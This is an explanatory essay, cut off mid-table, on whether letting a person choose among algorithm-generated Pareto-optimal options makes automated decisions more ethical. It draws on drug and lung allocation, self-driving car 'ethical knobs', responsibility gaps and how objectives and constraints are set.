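# Whether human choice among algorithm-generated options makes automated decisions more ethical

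## Choosing from options that an algorithm has generated

In some automated decision systems, an algorithm generates several options, each better in some respects and worse in others, and a person picks one. Supporters say that this leaves the ethical choice with a human. Critics answer that the person mostly takes on the blame, while the people who built the system still control the options.

In a simple invented case, a health planner has 400 courses of a drug and 1,000 patients who will die without it, 500 in each of two groups. The drug saves 60% of the patients who receive it in group A and 40% in group B, where more people have other illnesses. Software works through the possible ways to split the courses between the groups and shows the planner four of them.

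| Option | Courses to A / B | Lives saved | Survival in A | Survival in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 / 0 | 240 | 48% | 0% | 48 points |
| 2 | 300 / 100 | 220 | 36% | 8% | 28 points |
| 3 | 200 / 200 | 200 | 24% | 16% | 8 points |
| 4 | 160 / 240 | 192 | 19.2% | 19.2% | none |

The planner must pick one. Moving from option 1 to option 4 closes the gap but results in 48 more deaths, and the planner cannot determine by further calculation whether that trade-off is justified.

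The four rows form an option set, the alternatives that an algorithm computes and shows to a person, who must or may choose one. The planner is the operator, the person who chooses when the system is in use. The patients are the affected people, who bear the consequences and usually take no part in the choice. The last column measures disparate impact, a difference between groups in how much a decision procedure helps or harms them.

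Researchers find the same conflict in more realistic models. According to *Inherent Trade-offs in the Fair Allocation of Treatments* (2020), reserving more vaccine doses for protected groups can increase total deaths where those groups have lower mortality. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) models a planner with too few ventilators, who can follow an "efficient" policy or a "fair" one that treats as many of the worst-off patients as possible. Every other policy in the model is worse than one of these two, so the planner really has only two options.

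### Objectives and the Pareto frontier

An objective is a measured quantity that the algorithm tries to raise or lower. The drug planner's software has two objectives, lives saved and the gap between groups. The comparison leaves out anything that nobody has made an objective, even if it matters a great deal to someone. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, give the example of delivery routes, where analysts usually look for the shortest or quickest route and seldom ask where the driver would like to stop for lunch.

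All four rows in the table are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other available option matches them on every objective and beats them on at least one. A split of 100 courses to A and 300 to B is not Pareto-optimal. It would save 180 people and leave group B 12 points ahead, and option 3 does better on both counts, so the software discards it. With these numbers, 241 splits are Pareto-optimal, and together they make up the Pareto frontier. Somebody decided to show the planner only four of them.

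Discarding options below the frontier can help, because some options that sound fair are wasteful. *Learning to be Fair* (2021) studies a public service with a limited budget for rides that help its clients appear in court. Handing out the rides at random treats demographic groups equally, but it lies below the frontier because a more careful allocation could get more people to court.

### Full automation, single recommendations and scores

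If the designers could say in advance how many lives a point of gap is worth, the software could apply that exchange rate and act without showing the planner any options, which would be full automation. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction between automating a decision and offering options, for systems that learn from rewards. If the designers know the utility function (the formula that combines several objectives into one number) and it will not change, the system can learn a single policy. If the formula is unknown, unstable or hard to write down, the system can learn a set of policies, and stakeholders can select one. Offering a set of options postpones weighing the objectives until someone can see what each choice would bring.

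A single recommendation is one proposed decision or score that a person can accept or override. Suppose the planner's screen showed only option 2. The planner could refuse it, but wouldn't know that another option would save 20 more lives while widening the gap by 20 points. A score gives the operator even less guidance, because it doesn't propose an action. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed a tool of this kind in 2017. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending, and officers then decided between custody and rehabilitation. They frequently followed the tool, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions.

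Those officers provided human oversight in the formal sense, since they had the power to check, change or stop an automated decision before it took effect. The EU's AI Act requires such oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the consolidated text of July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, or decide not to use the system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the duty will take effect in December 2027 for sensitive uses such as education and criminal justice, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

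The Durham case illustrates automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this is the only psychological bias the Act mentions by name, and that the Act requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. The bias is fairly easy to picture when an operator clicks "accept" on a single recommendation, but it can be harder to notice when the operator chooses from a set of options. The drug planner might deliberate carefully over the four rows and never wonder whether the survival figure for group B is correct, or what the other 237 splits looked like. The EDPS makes the related point that decision-support systems in general filter the options, which can frame a choice before the operator has begun to think about it.

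### Closed and open sets

An option set is closed if the person must pick from it, and open if the person may choose something else. The planner's set is open if the software will accept a split of 250 and 150 typed in by hand.

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) built a closed set into a game about fighting wildfires. At each turn, an AI agent scores the burning tiles on a map. The game fades tiles that score too far below the best one and prevents the player from selecting them. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how far below the best a selectable tile can score. At 1, the player can choose any tile. Apart from a little deliberate randomness, only the top-ranked tile remains at 0, so the player carries out the agent's choice. A closed set can therefore allow anything from free choice to full automation,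 so knowing that a person chose from one reveals very little about how much choice they had.

Designers who forbid experts to choose outside the set want complementarity, in which a person and an algorithm together do better than either alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) argues that if experts may choose outside the set, good results depend on their understanding when to trust it, which is a lot to expect. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) offers evidence for this concern. It compares a strict version with a lenient one in an image-labelling task, and people consistently did better under the strict version. When they were free to choose outside the set, they found the right label in some cases where the set lacked it, but they chose a wrong label in more cases where the set contained the right one.

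That result applies poorly to the drug planner. An experimenter can count errors in labelling images because each image has a correct label, but no row in the planner's table is the correct one. A planner who insists on a fifth option may be making a mistake or objecting to how the designers measured the gap, and measuring accuracy can't show which. A closed set of options with no way to disregard the whole output would also be hard to reconcile with Article 14.

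### One case at a time, or one policy for everyone

In radiotherapy, software can compute several dose plans for one patient, each balancing the dose to the tumour against the dose to healthy organs differently, and a clinician picks one. Military staffs have tried software that drafts several courses of action for a commander to compare. In both settings, people choose case by case. They can also choose once and apply the result to everyone as a policy. The Darden School of Business reports, for example, that San Francisco's school district chose its start times for 2021–2022 with the help of algorithms that had found thousands of reasonable schedules.

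The closest real counterpart to the drug planner is also a choice by policy. In the United States, a points formula ranks patients for donated lungs by weighing six attributes, including medical urgency, expected survival after the transplant and distance from the donor hospital. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes how a committee of the national transplant network, the OPTN, arrived at the weights. Such committees had usually tried out a few weights, simulated the results and revised. This time, a team from MIT and the network's operator reversed the procedure, so that a user set targets for the outcomes, such as a limit on how far lungs travel, and an algorithm returned the weights that would best meet them.

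One of the resulting graphs plots deaths on the waiting list against the median distance that lungs travel, with each dot representing a complete national policy. Some policies kept the same median distance as the old one and had over 100 fewer deaths a year. The curve bent where the formula gave about 10% of its weight to the ease of getting the organ to the patient. Reducing that weight further made lungs travel further but saved hardly any more lives, while increasing it quickly raised the number of deaths. The committee chose 10%, and the policy took effect on 9 March 2023. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* reports that simulations projected a fall of roughly 20% in waiting-list mortality.

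Since that day, the formula has ranked the patients whenever a lung becomes available, and nobody has picked from a set of options. To a patient, the ranking is automated, and the human choice came earlier, in a committee's vote.

A policy treats like cases alike, and people can debate it publicly beforehand, but it may not suit conditions that differ from those in which it was chosen. In the ventilator model of *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, the planner becomes more likely to prioritize efficiency over the worst-off as supply shrinks, so a rule chosen in an ordinary year may be wrong in a crisis. An operator who chooses case by case can respond to such changes, and to facts that no objective captures, but many separately defensible choices can add up to a gap between groups that nobody intended or noticed.

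### Three meanings of "more ethical"

People who say that letting a person choose among an algorithm's options is more ethical than full automation may mean that it brings better outcomes on stated measures, such as more lives saved or a smaller gap between groups. This is the easiest of the claims to test, once everyone has agreed on the measures.

They may mean instead that someone entitled to make the choice has made it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that this is a separate matter, because accuracy, fairness or efficiency cannot establish why a given person may hold power over others. A stranger who allocated the drug well would still have had no right to do so. Stone and Mittelstadt also count the specialists who design a system among those who wield power through it, and Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, lists shaping people's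 options as one of the main ways of exercising power. So even if the planner's job entitles them to choose, the specialists' part in shaping the options also needs authorising. Who chooses also matters in practice, because people want different outcomes. In a survey about the court rides in *Learning to be Fair*, Democrats and Republicans both wanted, on average, about half of the rides to go to Black clients, but views varied widely within each party.

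The remaining meaning is accountability, which requires a person or body to explain the decision, correct it if it was wrong and answer for the harm. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) holds that public agencies need accuracy but also owe people reasons, participation and review. Accountability can be harder to achieve when some people build the options and others choose among them. Bellenguez and colleagues describe how responsibility for some problems is left undefined because the analyst and the decision-maker each believe the other is dealing with them.

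An arrangement can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Suppose the drug software used to apply option 1 automatically, and an elected health board now chooses from the four options and votes for option 3. People with a mandate now make the choice, and the gap falls from 48 points to 8, but 40 more patients die. If the contract also makes the board answerable for the software firm's survival estimates, which its members cannot check, it becomes less clear who is accountable.

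The OPTN committee considered giving extra weight to blood type in its new lung allocation policy, because patients with type O can accept lungs only from type O donors. It decided against this because simulations by the national transplant registry showed transplant rates for type O patients rising under every scenario. In the first three months of the policy, their transplants instead fell from 308 to 276, while transplants rose for every other blood type, according to the OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023). Type O patients made up about half of the waiting list, but their share of transplants fell from 45.8% to 35.4%. The registry's staff found that their simulation had wrongly let patients receive lungs from donors with incompatible blood types. Because this error affected every scenario, the committee could not have discovered it by comparing them.

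The arrangement largely meets the standard of entitlement, since a recognised committee made the choice and the network's board approved it. It also did fairly well on accountability. The committee had planned from the start to monitor transplants by blood type, it published what it found, and a corrected formula took effect on 27 September 2023. Transplants for type O patients then rose by 11.6%, according to *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*, published by HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network. The arrangement failed on outcome, although that judgement depends on the measure used. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification* (2025) estimates that using the corrected formula from the beginning would have left total deaths on the waiting list unchanged, at about 105. It would have moved some 58 transplants to type O patients, and between four and five fewer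 type O patients would have died waiting.

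## The argument for giving the trade-off to a person

The case for option sets is an argument about who should weigh one value against another. It runs roughly as follows:

1. When values conflict, no technical method can determine how much of one is worth giving up for another.
2. A system that pursues a single combined objective needs an answer anyway, so its engineers supply one.
3. An algorithm can find the efficient trade-offs without that answer.
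4. If a person then picks one of those trade-offs, the ethical choice belongs to that person and not to the engineers.

Supporters often add that whoever picks is also morally responsible for the result. That is a separate claim, and it is harder to defend.

### Weights that engineers have to invent

Some philosophers would reject the opening premise. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, calls a choice tragic when two values compete, one has to give way, and either decision leaves a moral "taint". A doctor who can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old, but not both, seems to face such a choice. Danaher reports two arguments against calling it tragic. One is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the doctor never had a duty to save both. The other comes from consequentialists, who judge acts by their results and might tell the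 doctor to save whichever patient stands to gain more years of healthy life. But the premise holds even if the consequentialists are right, because their answer comes from a moral theory that the doctor can't test by running the software for longer.

Engineers still have to express the trade-off in numbers. Mannion, Heintz and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective Decision Making for Trustworthy AI* (2021), ask what penalty a self-driving car should receive in training for hitting a piece of street furniture. It could be 10 points, 100 or a million, and nothing in the problem favours one figure over another. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual process for a reservoir that supplies electricity and irrigation. The engineers reward power output, penalise floods and water shortages, run the system, and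 adjust the numbers until they find its behaviour acceptable. They guess what the government wants from its reservoir and how each adjustment will change the outcome. Hayes and colleagues say this puts "decision power where it does not belong: with the engineers".

An engineer can badly misjudge the effect of a weight, as the drug planner's example shows. Each point taken off the gap between the groups means exactly one fewer life saved. Suppose the software scores each split of the drug as the lives saved minus a weight multiplied by the gap. It then selects option 1, which gives group B nothing, at any weight below 1, and option 4 at any weight above 1. At exactly 1, all 241 efficient splits tie. Raising the weight from 0.9 to 1.1 therefore means 48 fewer lives saved. No weight singles out option 3, so a planner who would have accepted that compromise can't get it by asking the engineer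 to raise the weight a little.

A weighted sum, then, cannot express every preference that people reasonably hold. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) similarly criticise AI systems that maximise a single expected utility. They argue that ethical, legal and safety frameworks all require such systems to consider several conflicting factors, which this method handles poorly. They propose keeping the objectives separate and selecting actions by non-linear rules. A rule such as "save as many people as possible while keeping the gap under 10 points" would bring the planner close to option 3. But software can apply that rule without a person present, so the proposal supports keeping objectives separate but does not by itself justify giving the choice to a person.

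Keeping objectives separate also makes a system easier to question. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has smashed a vase. If it learned from one combined score, it can report only that steering away would have lowered the score by 3.451. If it learned from separate objectives, it can report that steering away would have spared the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then dispute the estimate, or accept it and object that the vase mattered more.

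### Computing the trade-offs first

Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney (2020), in *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility*, show how a policy maker might be given the trade-off between profit and fairness. They used records of 1,000 German borrowers to build a model that predicts who will repay a loan. A lender could set one minimum predicted chance of repayment for applicants under 26 and another for older applicants. Zhang and colleagues sampled 10,000 pairs of these thresholds and discarded about half because they put one group's approval rate below 80% of the other's, a limit drawn from US employment guidelines. They plotted the remaining pairs on graphs of profit against two measures of fairness.

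The policy maker looks at the graphs and then rates, on a scale of 1 to 9, how much more important each measure is than each of the others. Software converts the ratings into weights and searches for the best thresholds. Zhang and colleagues worked through four sets of ratings, assuming that a repaid loan earns $2,000 and a default costs $10,000.

| Priority | Profit per applicant | Gap in approval rates | Gap in error rates |
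|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | $130 | 6 points | 11 points |
| Equal approval rates | $40 | none | 14 points |
| Equal error rates | −$250 | 8 points | none |
| Profit and approval rates equally, error rates half as much | $110 | 1 point | 14 points |

Giving up $20 per applicant nearly closes the gap in approval rates, but closing the last percentage point costs another $70. Equalizing error rates would put the lender out of business. A lender who saw only the top row might assume that equal treatment is expensive, which is a good reason to compute the trade-offs before anyone commits to a weighting.

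Zhang and colleagues don't show that policy makers would use the graphs well. They chose the ratings themselves, had not yet tried the tool on users, and expected people to have trouble understanding the fairness measures. The policy maker also still has to state weights. The graphs make those weights better informed, and a policy maker has a better claim to set them than an engineer does, but the software picks the final thresholds.

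According to Vamplew and colleagues (2024), most methods for learning a set of policies are efficient only for a small number of objectives, and most work considers between two and four. They mention a well-known theory of basic human values that would need ten. Even when a system learns a set of policies, a person may not get to choose among them. One system they describe picks a policy itself. If the user seems displeased, it apologises, revises its estimate of what the user wants and switches to another policy.

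### The ethical knob

The most detailed version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. When a crash is unavoidable, software may determine who gets hurt. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) explore what would follow if passengers set the priorities. Their imagined car has a dial with three settings. The altruistic setting puts other people's lives ahead of the passengers', the impartial setting counts all lives equally, and the egoistic setting puts the passengers first. Contissa and colleagues apply the settings to three accidents in which somebody is certain to die.

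| The car must kill | Altruistic | Impartial | Egoistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians or one passer-by | Passer-by dies | Passer-by dies | Passer-by dies |
| One pedestrian or its passenger | Passenger dies | Preset default or random choice | Pedestrian dies |
| Several pedestrians or its passenger | Passenger dies | Passenger dies | Pedestrians die |

The accident in the top row doesn't endanger the passenger, so the car kills as few people as possible whatever its setting.

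Much of the knob's appeal is legal. Contissa and colleagues first consider a human driver who did not create the danger and who stays on course, killing the pedestrians. That driver could probably avoid punishment in all three accidents. If the alternative was to hit a passer-by, the law may treat killing someone deliberately as worse than letting others die. If the alternative was the driver's own death, the driver can plead necessity. The details vary by country, but this defence generally requires that the person faced a present danger of serious harm, did not cause it, could not otherwise avoid it, and responded in proportion to it.

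A programmer who makes this choice beforehand has a much weaker position. Writing the instruction is a deliberate act, so the programmer can't claim merely to have let people die, and the programmer's own life is not at risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that any legal system would accept a car programmed to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger. However, the necessity defence might excuse the same deaths if the passenger had selected the egoistic setting, because the passenger's own life was at stake.

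The excuse covers only criminal liability. The passenger might still have to pay compensation, and insurers would presumably charge more for the egoistic setting. The passenger would have no excuse if the car killed several pedestrians instead of one passer-by, since setting a dial in advance is as deliberate as programming.

The defence depends on the passenger being in danger, so it doesn't support the general argument, even though who made the choice seems to matter in law. The choice matters only because the person in danger made it. No outcome in the table endangers a health planner who picks option 1, and the same is true for a judge or a caseworker. Even for passengers the defence is uncertain, because they turn the dial before any danger is present.

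Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous knob for accidents in which each action carries some probability of death. The passenger chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for their own life, and other people's lives get the remainder. Suppose the weight is 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. The car compares 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 with 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and swerves, because 0.30 is the smaller expected loss. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, the second figure would drop to 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

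At extreme settings the results become hard to defend. If a passenger values their own life at 99 times anyone else's, the car will kill a pedestrian for certain to avoid a 2% risk to the passenger. Contissa and colleagues doubt that necessity could excuse this, and they leave it to legislators or courts to decide how much selfishness to permit.

The continuous knob also does not fit the argument it is supposed to illustrate, because the passenger never sees a list of outcomes. They pick a weight, and its effect depends on probabilities that the car will estimate in some future accident. The reservoir engineers were in a similar position, since they had to guess what effect their numbers would have.

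### Objections to personal settings

The philosopher Patrick Lin attacked adjustable ethics settings in *Wired* in 2014. He objected, among other things, that a manufacturer doesn't escape liability by offering them. Contissa and colleagues concede this for settings that permit an illegal choice, since somebody designed them to do so. Lin has also pointed out that ethics settings turn reactions into deliberate decisions. Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja (2020), in *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap*, treat this as an advantage, because people can reflect on what they want to protect. But an owner who chose the egoistic setting at home lacks the excuse of a driver who swerves into a cyclist in panic.

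Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller object that personal settings would leave everyone worse off. Each passenger is safer in a car that protects its passengers first, whatever other people choose. But if everyone chooses this setting, more people die than if every car minimised total harm, and everyone's own risk goes up. People who are willing to sacrifice themselves at first will eventually switch when they notice that others are taking advantage of them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices lead to a result that nobody wants. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require all cars to use the same setting, one that minimises harm to everyone affected.

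Survey evidence supports Gogoll and Müller's account of the incentives. In three online surveys from 2015, which Contissa and colleagues summarise, people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. The surveys also raise a problem for Gogoll and Müller, because most respondents disliked the idea of a law requiring the harm-minimising setting. If such a law led people to stay with ordinary cars, and those cars crash more often, the law could cause more deaths than it prevented.

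In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović rejects both owner-selected and compulsory settings. An owner who selects the egoistic setting uses other people merely as a means of staying alive, and can't presume that they would agree to it. A state that makes a setting compulsory uses people in the same way, and also takes an important moral decision away from individuals. Bracanović would give cars no rule for choosing one life over another. Soltanzadeh and colleagues argue that this leaves the outcome to learning algorithms, whose decisions may look random to observers. Someone will still die in the accident, and the disagreement is about whether it is worse for that death to happen by design.

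Formosa (2022) takes a middle position in *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*, arguing for compulsory default settings that users can change within limits. Soltanzadeh and colleagues would also limit the choice, forbidding any setting that discriminated by race or gender. German law already imposes some limits. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, reports that a 2021 act forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics. A 2022 decree adds that a self-driving car must not rank the safety of other people below that of its occupants. Lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule" because it followed a Mercedes representative's statement that the company's cars would put their occupants first. The rule would seem to forbid the egoistic setting, which would remove most of the reason for having a knob.

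### From picking to being responsible

Even if the person who picks makes the ethical choice, they may not be morally responsible for what happens. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) distinguishes being a cause of an outcome from deserving praise or blame for it. A scientist who stumbles and breaks a tube of poison is a cause of the deaths that follow, but one who drops the tube on purpose is also to blame for them. A planner who clicks on a row is certainly a cause of its consequences, but that alone doesn't make the planner blameworthy.

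Philosophers usually say that a person is responsible only if they had control over what happened and knew what they were doing. Porter (2021) identifies these two conditions as the main difficulty when autonomous systems cause unforeseen harm. Many philosophers add that the person must have had an acceptable alternative, which is why people tend to excuse someone who acted under a serious threat.

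The drug planner meets these conditions only in part. They choose one of the four rows but don't control which rows appear. They know the projected number of deaths but can't check the survival rates behind it. The four options may not include an acceptable alternative, and someone forced to choose among bad plans has not endorsed the least bad one. The planner is therefore responsible for preferring option 3 to option 1, given what the screen showed. If the survival rate for group B is wrong, it would be unfair to blame the planner for the resulting deaths, unless they had reason to doubt the figure or a duty to check it. The lung committee is likewise responsible for the weights it chose, but hardly for the error hidden in its simulations.

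This limits an argument that Soltanzadeh and colleagues make for adjustable settings. They hold that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that settings give people control over outcomes that would otherwise depend on unpredictable software. Manufacturers would be responsible for providing the settings, and users for what they select. In the military case, commanders would be responsible specifically for the intended effects of their settings. But settings give nobody control over unintended harms, which are the ones that worry most people.

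McDermid, Morgan and Porter describe a responsibility gap as a situation where the normal conditions for holding people morally responsible for a harm are absent. Danaher traces the idea to Andreas Matthias, who argued that the makers of machines that learn from experience can't fully determine what the machines will do. Society must then either accept harms for which nobody is responsible or give up the machines. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons and concluded that armies should not use them, because a just war requires someone to answer for the killing.

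Option sets seem to close the responsibility gap by putting a person at the end of the process, but they may create a different problem, in which many people are responsible and it is hard to say how much. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* distinguishes this problem from a true gap, where nobody is responsible. Its example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another had not checked them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Similarly, the people who collected the data, defined the objectives, selected the rows and picked one can all contribute to a bad choice from an option set. The person who picked is the easiest to identify, but that is a poor reason to assign them all the blame.

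Danaher questions whether closing every responsibility gap is desirable. People cope with tragic choices by pretending they are not tragic, by passing them to someone else, or by making them and living with the consequences. Passing the choice to another person only moves the burden, but passing it to a machine might relieve everyone, if society accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible for the result. Danaher claims only that this is sometimes worthwhile, and adds that some designs make tragic choices harder to bear. A screen that shows a doctor four ways of distributing ventilators, with the deaths listed beside each, could well be such a design.

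The second premise of the original argument is the problem for Danaher's proposal. If a machine allocates the ventilators, someone has already decided how it ranks patients, so the choice has moved to its engineers. They may find the choice easier to bear because they never meet the patients, but that is not obviously an improvement. Danaher's argument is more persuasive when a legitimate body has already approved the ranking and automation only spares an exhausted doctor from having to apply it at the bedside.

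Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven take a different approach, focusing on the kind of control people need over a system, regardless of who makes the final choice. They propose two conditions for what they call meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

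An option set can help with tracking, because the outcome will vary with how much the planner cares about the gap. It doesn't help with reasons that no objective represents, such as a belief that parents of young children should come first. Tracing depends on what people understand, so picking a row without knowing where the figures came from isn't enough to satisfy it. On this account, meaningful control doesn't require a person to choose each time. The American lung formula could satisfy both conditions through the committee and staff who designed it and monitor its results.

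### Standing to choose for other people

Even a well-informed operator may have no right to make the choice. The passenger with the ethical knob at least has their own life at stake, but the pedestrian has not agreed to let the passenger decide. The drug planner risks nothing and decides for 1,000 other people. Hayes and colleagues complain that engineers make decisions that belong to others, such as a government, and the same complaint applies to an operator who happens to be using the software.

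Kirchmair raises this objection against both manufacturers and car owners, arguing that private parties are not entitled to decide who lives and who dies, except in emergencies such as a threat to their own lives, so the law has to settle how self-driving cars behave. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, finds the same omission in research on human oversight, which mostly examines whether the judge, doctor or recruiter exercises good judgement. Ji thinks it matters more whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and help reshape it. Giving the operator a set of options does not help that person do any of these things.

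The usual reply is that people with a mandate can choose a policy once, in public. Vamplew and colleagues (2024) suggest that stakeholders could choose from a computed set of policies by consultation or vote. This would take everyone's interests into account only if the objectives covered everything any stakeholder considers relevant and the final choice reflected all their interests. They warn that the process would be slow and would have the known defects of voting systems. It would still answer the objection better than leaving the choice to whoever is on duty.

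Choosing in advance also has a moral advantage, which the German government's ethics commission on automated driving identified in 2017. Nobody knows before an accident who the victims will be, so a policy that lowers the risk equally for every road user is in everyone's interest when it is adopted, even the people it later sacrifices. This reasoning works fairly well for traffic because most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians.

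It works much less well for the drug. A patient who didn't know their group would favour option 1, which gives a 24% chance of survival, against 19.2% under option 4. But patients or their doctors do know, and option 1 gives someone in group B no chance of survival. When a trade-off is between groups and people can tell which one they are in, a public vote may just let the larger group outvote the smaller one. Bracanović makes the broader point that a majority can approve of something wrong. That is true, but the objection about standing was about who may decide, not whether the policy is right.

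Public bodies can also decline to choose. The German commission, chaired by a former constitutional judge and including lawyers and philosophers, could not agree on whether a car may kill one person to save several. Its report forbids offsetting one victim against another, yet says that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. According to Kirchmair, the 2021 act neither prohibits such offsetting nor requires cars to save the greater number, and the 2022 decree left the question open. The people who program the cars still have to decide within those limits.

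## How the options are computed and what is settled beforehand

The programmers of a self-driving car decide in advance what it will do in a crash. Designers of option sets leave the final choice to an operator, but they first choose the objectives, decide how to measure them and set limits that every option must respect. Software then searches for options and discards the dominated ones, which are worse than some other option on at least one objective and better on none. The remaining options form the Pareto frontier, which the software narrows to a list short enough for a person to read. Each step involves a value judgement, and the operator usually sees only the result.

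### Choosing and measuring the objectives

In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) imagine a company that makes custom shirts and uses software to find the cheapest textiles. The software recommends a new factory, which turns out to have dangerous working conditions. The formula is the same whether the designers overlooked working conditions or left them out on purpose.

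Offering the company several options wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose the company adds delivery time as a second objective and asks to see the trade-offs. If the safe factory is both slower and more expensive than the dangerous one, the software discards it as dominated. The manager never sees the safe factory, so has no reason to ask about it.

Designers also decide what is open to change. Laufer and colleagues describe a transit authority that must set road tolls and decide how many lanes to reserve for carpools. It would be simpler to fix the number of lanes first and then compute the best toll, but tolls affect how many cars use the road, so the right number of lanes depends on the toll. The drug planner's software likewise takes the 400 courses as given. If a finance department chose that number, ordering more might save more lives than any split of the existing supply, but the table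 leaves out that option.

Once designers choose an objective, they need a way to measure it. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes a widely used algorithm for finding patients with high medical needs. Its designers used healthcare costs as a stand-in for need, which favoured white patients, and fewer Black patients received the support they needed. If such a system displayed ten options, all ten would contain the same error, much as every scenario did in the lung committee's simulations. Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, compare the ethical priorities of American organ allocation with the statistical models behind it. National rules require equitable allocation, but the current scores rely on predictions of mortality, which capture only part of what "equitable" might mean.

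Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, list six value-laden questions behind any frontier that sets fairness against the decision maker's goals:

1. How should one measure the benefit to the decision maker?
2. How should one measure the benefit or harm to the people affected?
3. Which groups should one compare?
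4. Which features give people a moral claim to equal consideration?
5. Is the goal equality, or some other pattern, such as doing the best for the worst-off group?
6. How much of the decision maker's benefit is fairness worth?

An operator who picks a point on the frontier answers only the last question.

The drug example shows how much the fifth question can matter. Measuring fairness as the gap between groups assumes that equality is the goal. Suppose the designers believe instead that each group should have a survival rate of at least 15%, and they measure only whether an option meets that minimum. Options 3 and 4 both pass, and option 3 saves eight more lives, so it dominates option 4. Options 1 and 2 both fail, and option 1 saves 20 more lives, so it dominates option 2. Only options 1 and 3 remain, and the option with equal survival rates has been eliminated.

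### Setting hard limits

A designer can treat a value either as an objective or as a constraint that every option must meet. Laufer and colleagues compare two ways for a city to provide transport. A private company might maximise profit while guaranteeing a certain level of service to low-income neighbourhoods. A public agency might maximise access while staying within a budget. Both arrangements account for access and cost, but they could produce very different bus services.

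The difference arises because a constraint stops mattering once an option satisfies it. Laufer and colleagues say that solutions therefore tend to "bump up against" constraints. A developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats will probably include the minimum. If the drug planner's designers cap the gap at 10 points and ask for the most lives saved, the software gives 210 courses to group A and 190 to group B. This saves 202 people and leaves a gap of exactly 10 points.

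A planner who sees only options within the cap also won't learn that removing it could save 38 more people. The designers may want this, since some limits express duties that nobody should trade away. Yan Jun Lin (2025), in *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation*, proposes two such limits for donor livers. The system would maximise the expected benefit of transplants, but it could not pass over a patient at high risk of dying soon for a marginal or uncertain gain. It also could not act on a predicted difference between patients unless the prediction was certain enough. Lin simulated the effects of different thresholds, but simulations can't determine which are right, so somebody still has to decide how high the risk and how certain the prediction must be.

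### Dominance and the weighted sum

Each option x has results f₁(x), f₂(x), …, fₘ(x) on m objectives, with signs chosen so that higher is always better. A gap between groups, for example, becomes a negative number. Option x dominates option y if fᵢ(x) ≥ fᵢ(y) for every objective i and fⱼ(x) > fⱼ(y) for at least one objective j. An option is Pareto-optimal if no available option dominates it.

A common way to search for such options is the weighted sum. The designers give each objective a positive weight, and the software finds the option with the highest total:

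S(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₘfₘ(x)

They can then change the weights and search again, adding to the option set whenever a different option wins.

Suppose a health authority compares five policies for placing emergency clinics. As in the drug example, each policy's score is lives saved minus a weight w times the gap between two groups.

| Policy | Lives saved | Gap | Score at w = 0.2 | Score at w = 0.6 | Score at w = 0.875 | Score at w = 1.2 |
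|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 46.0 | 38.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 |
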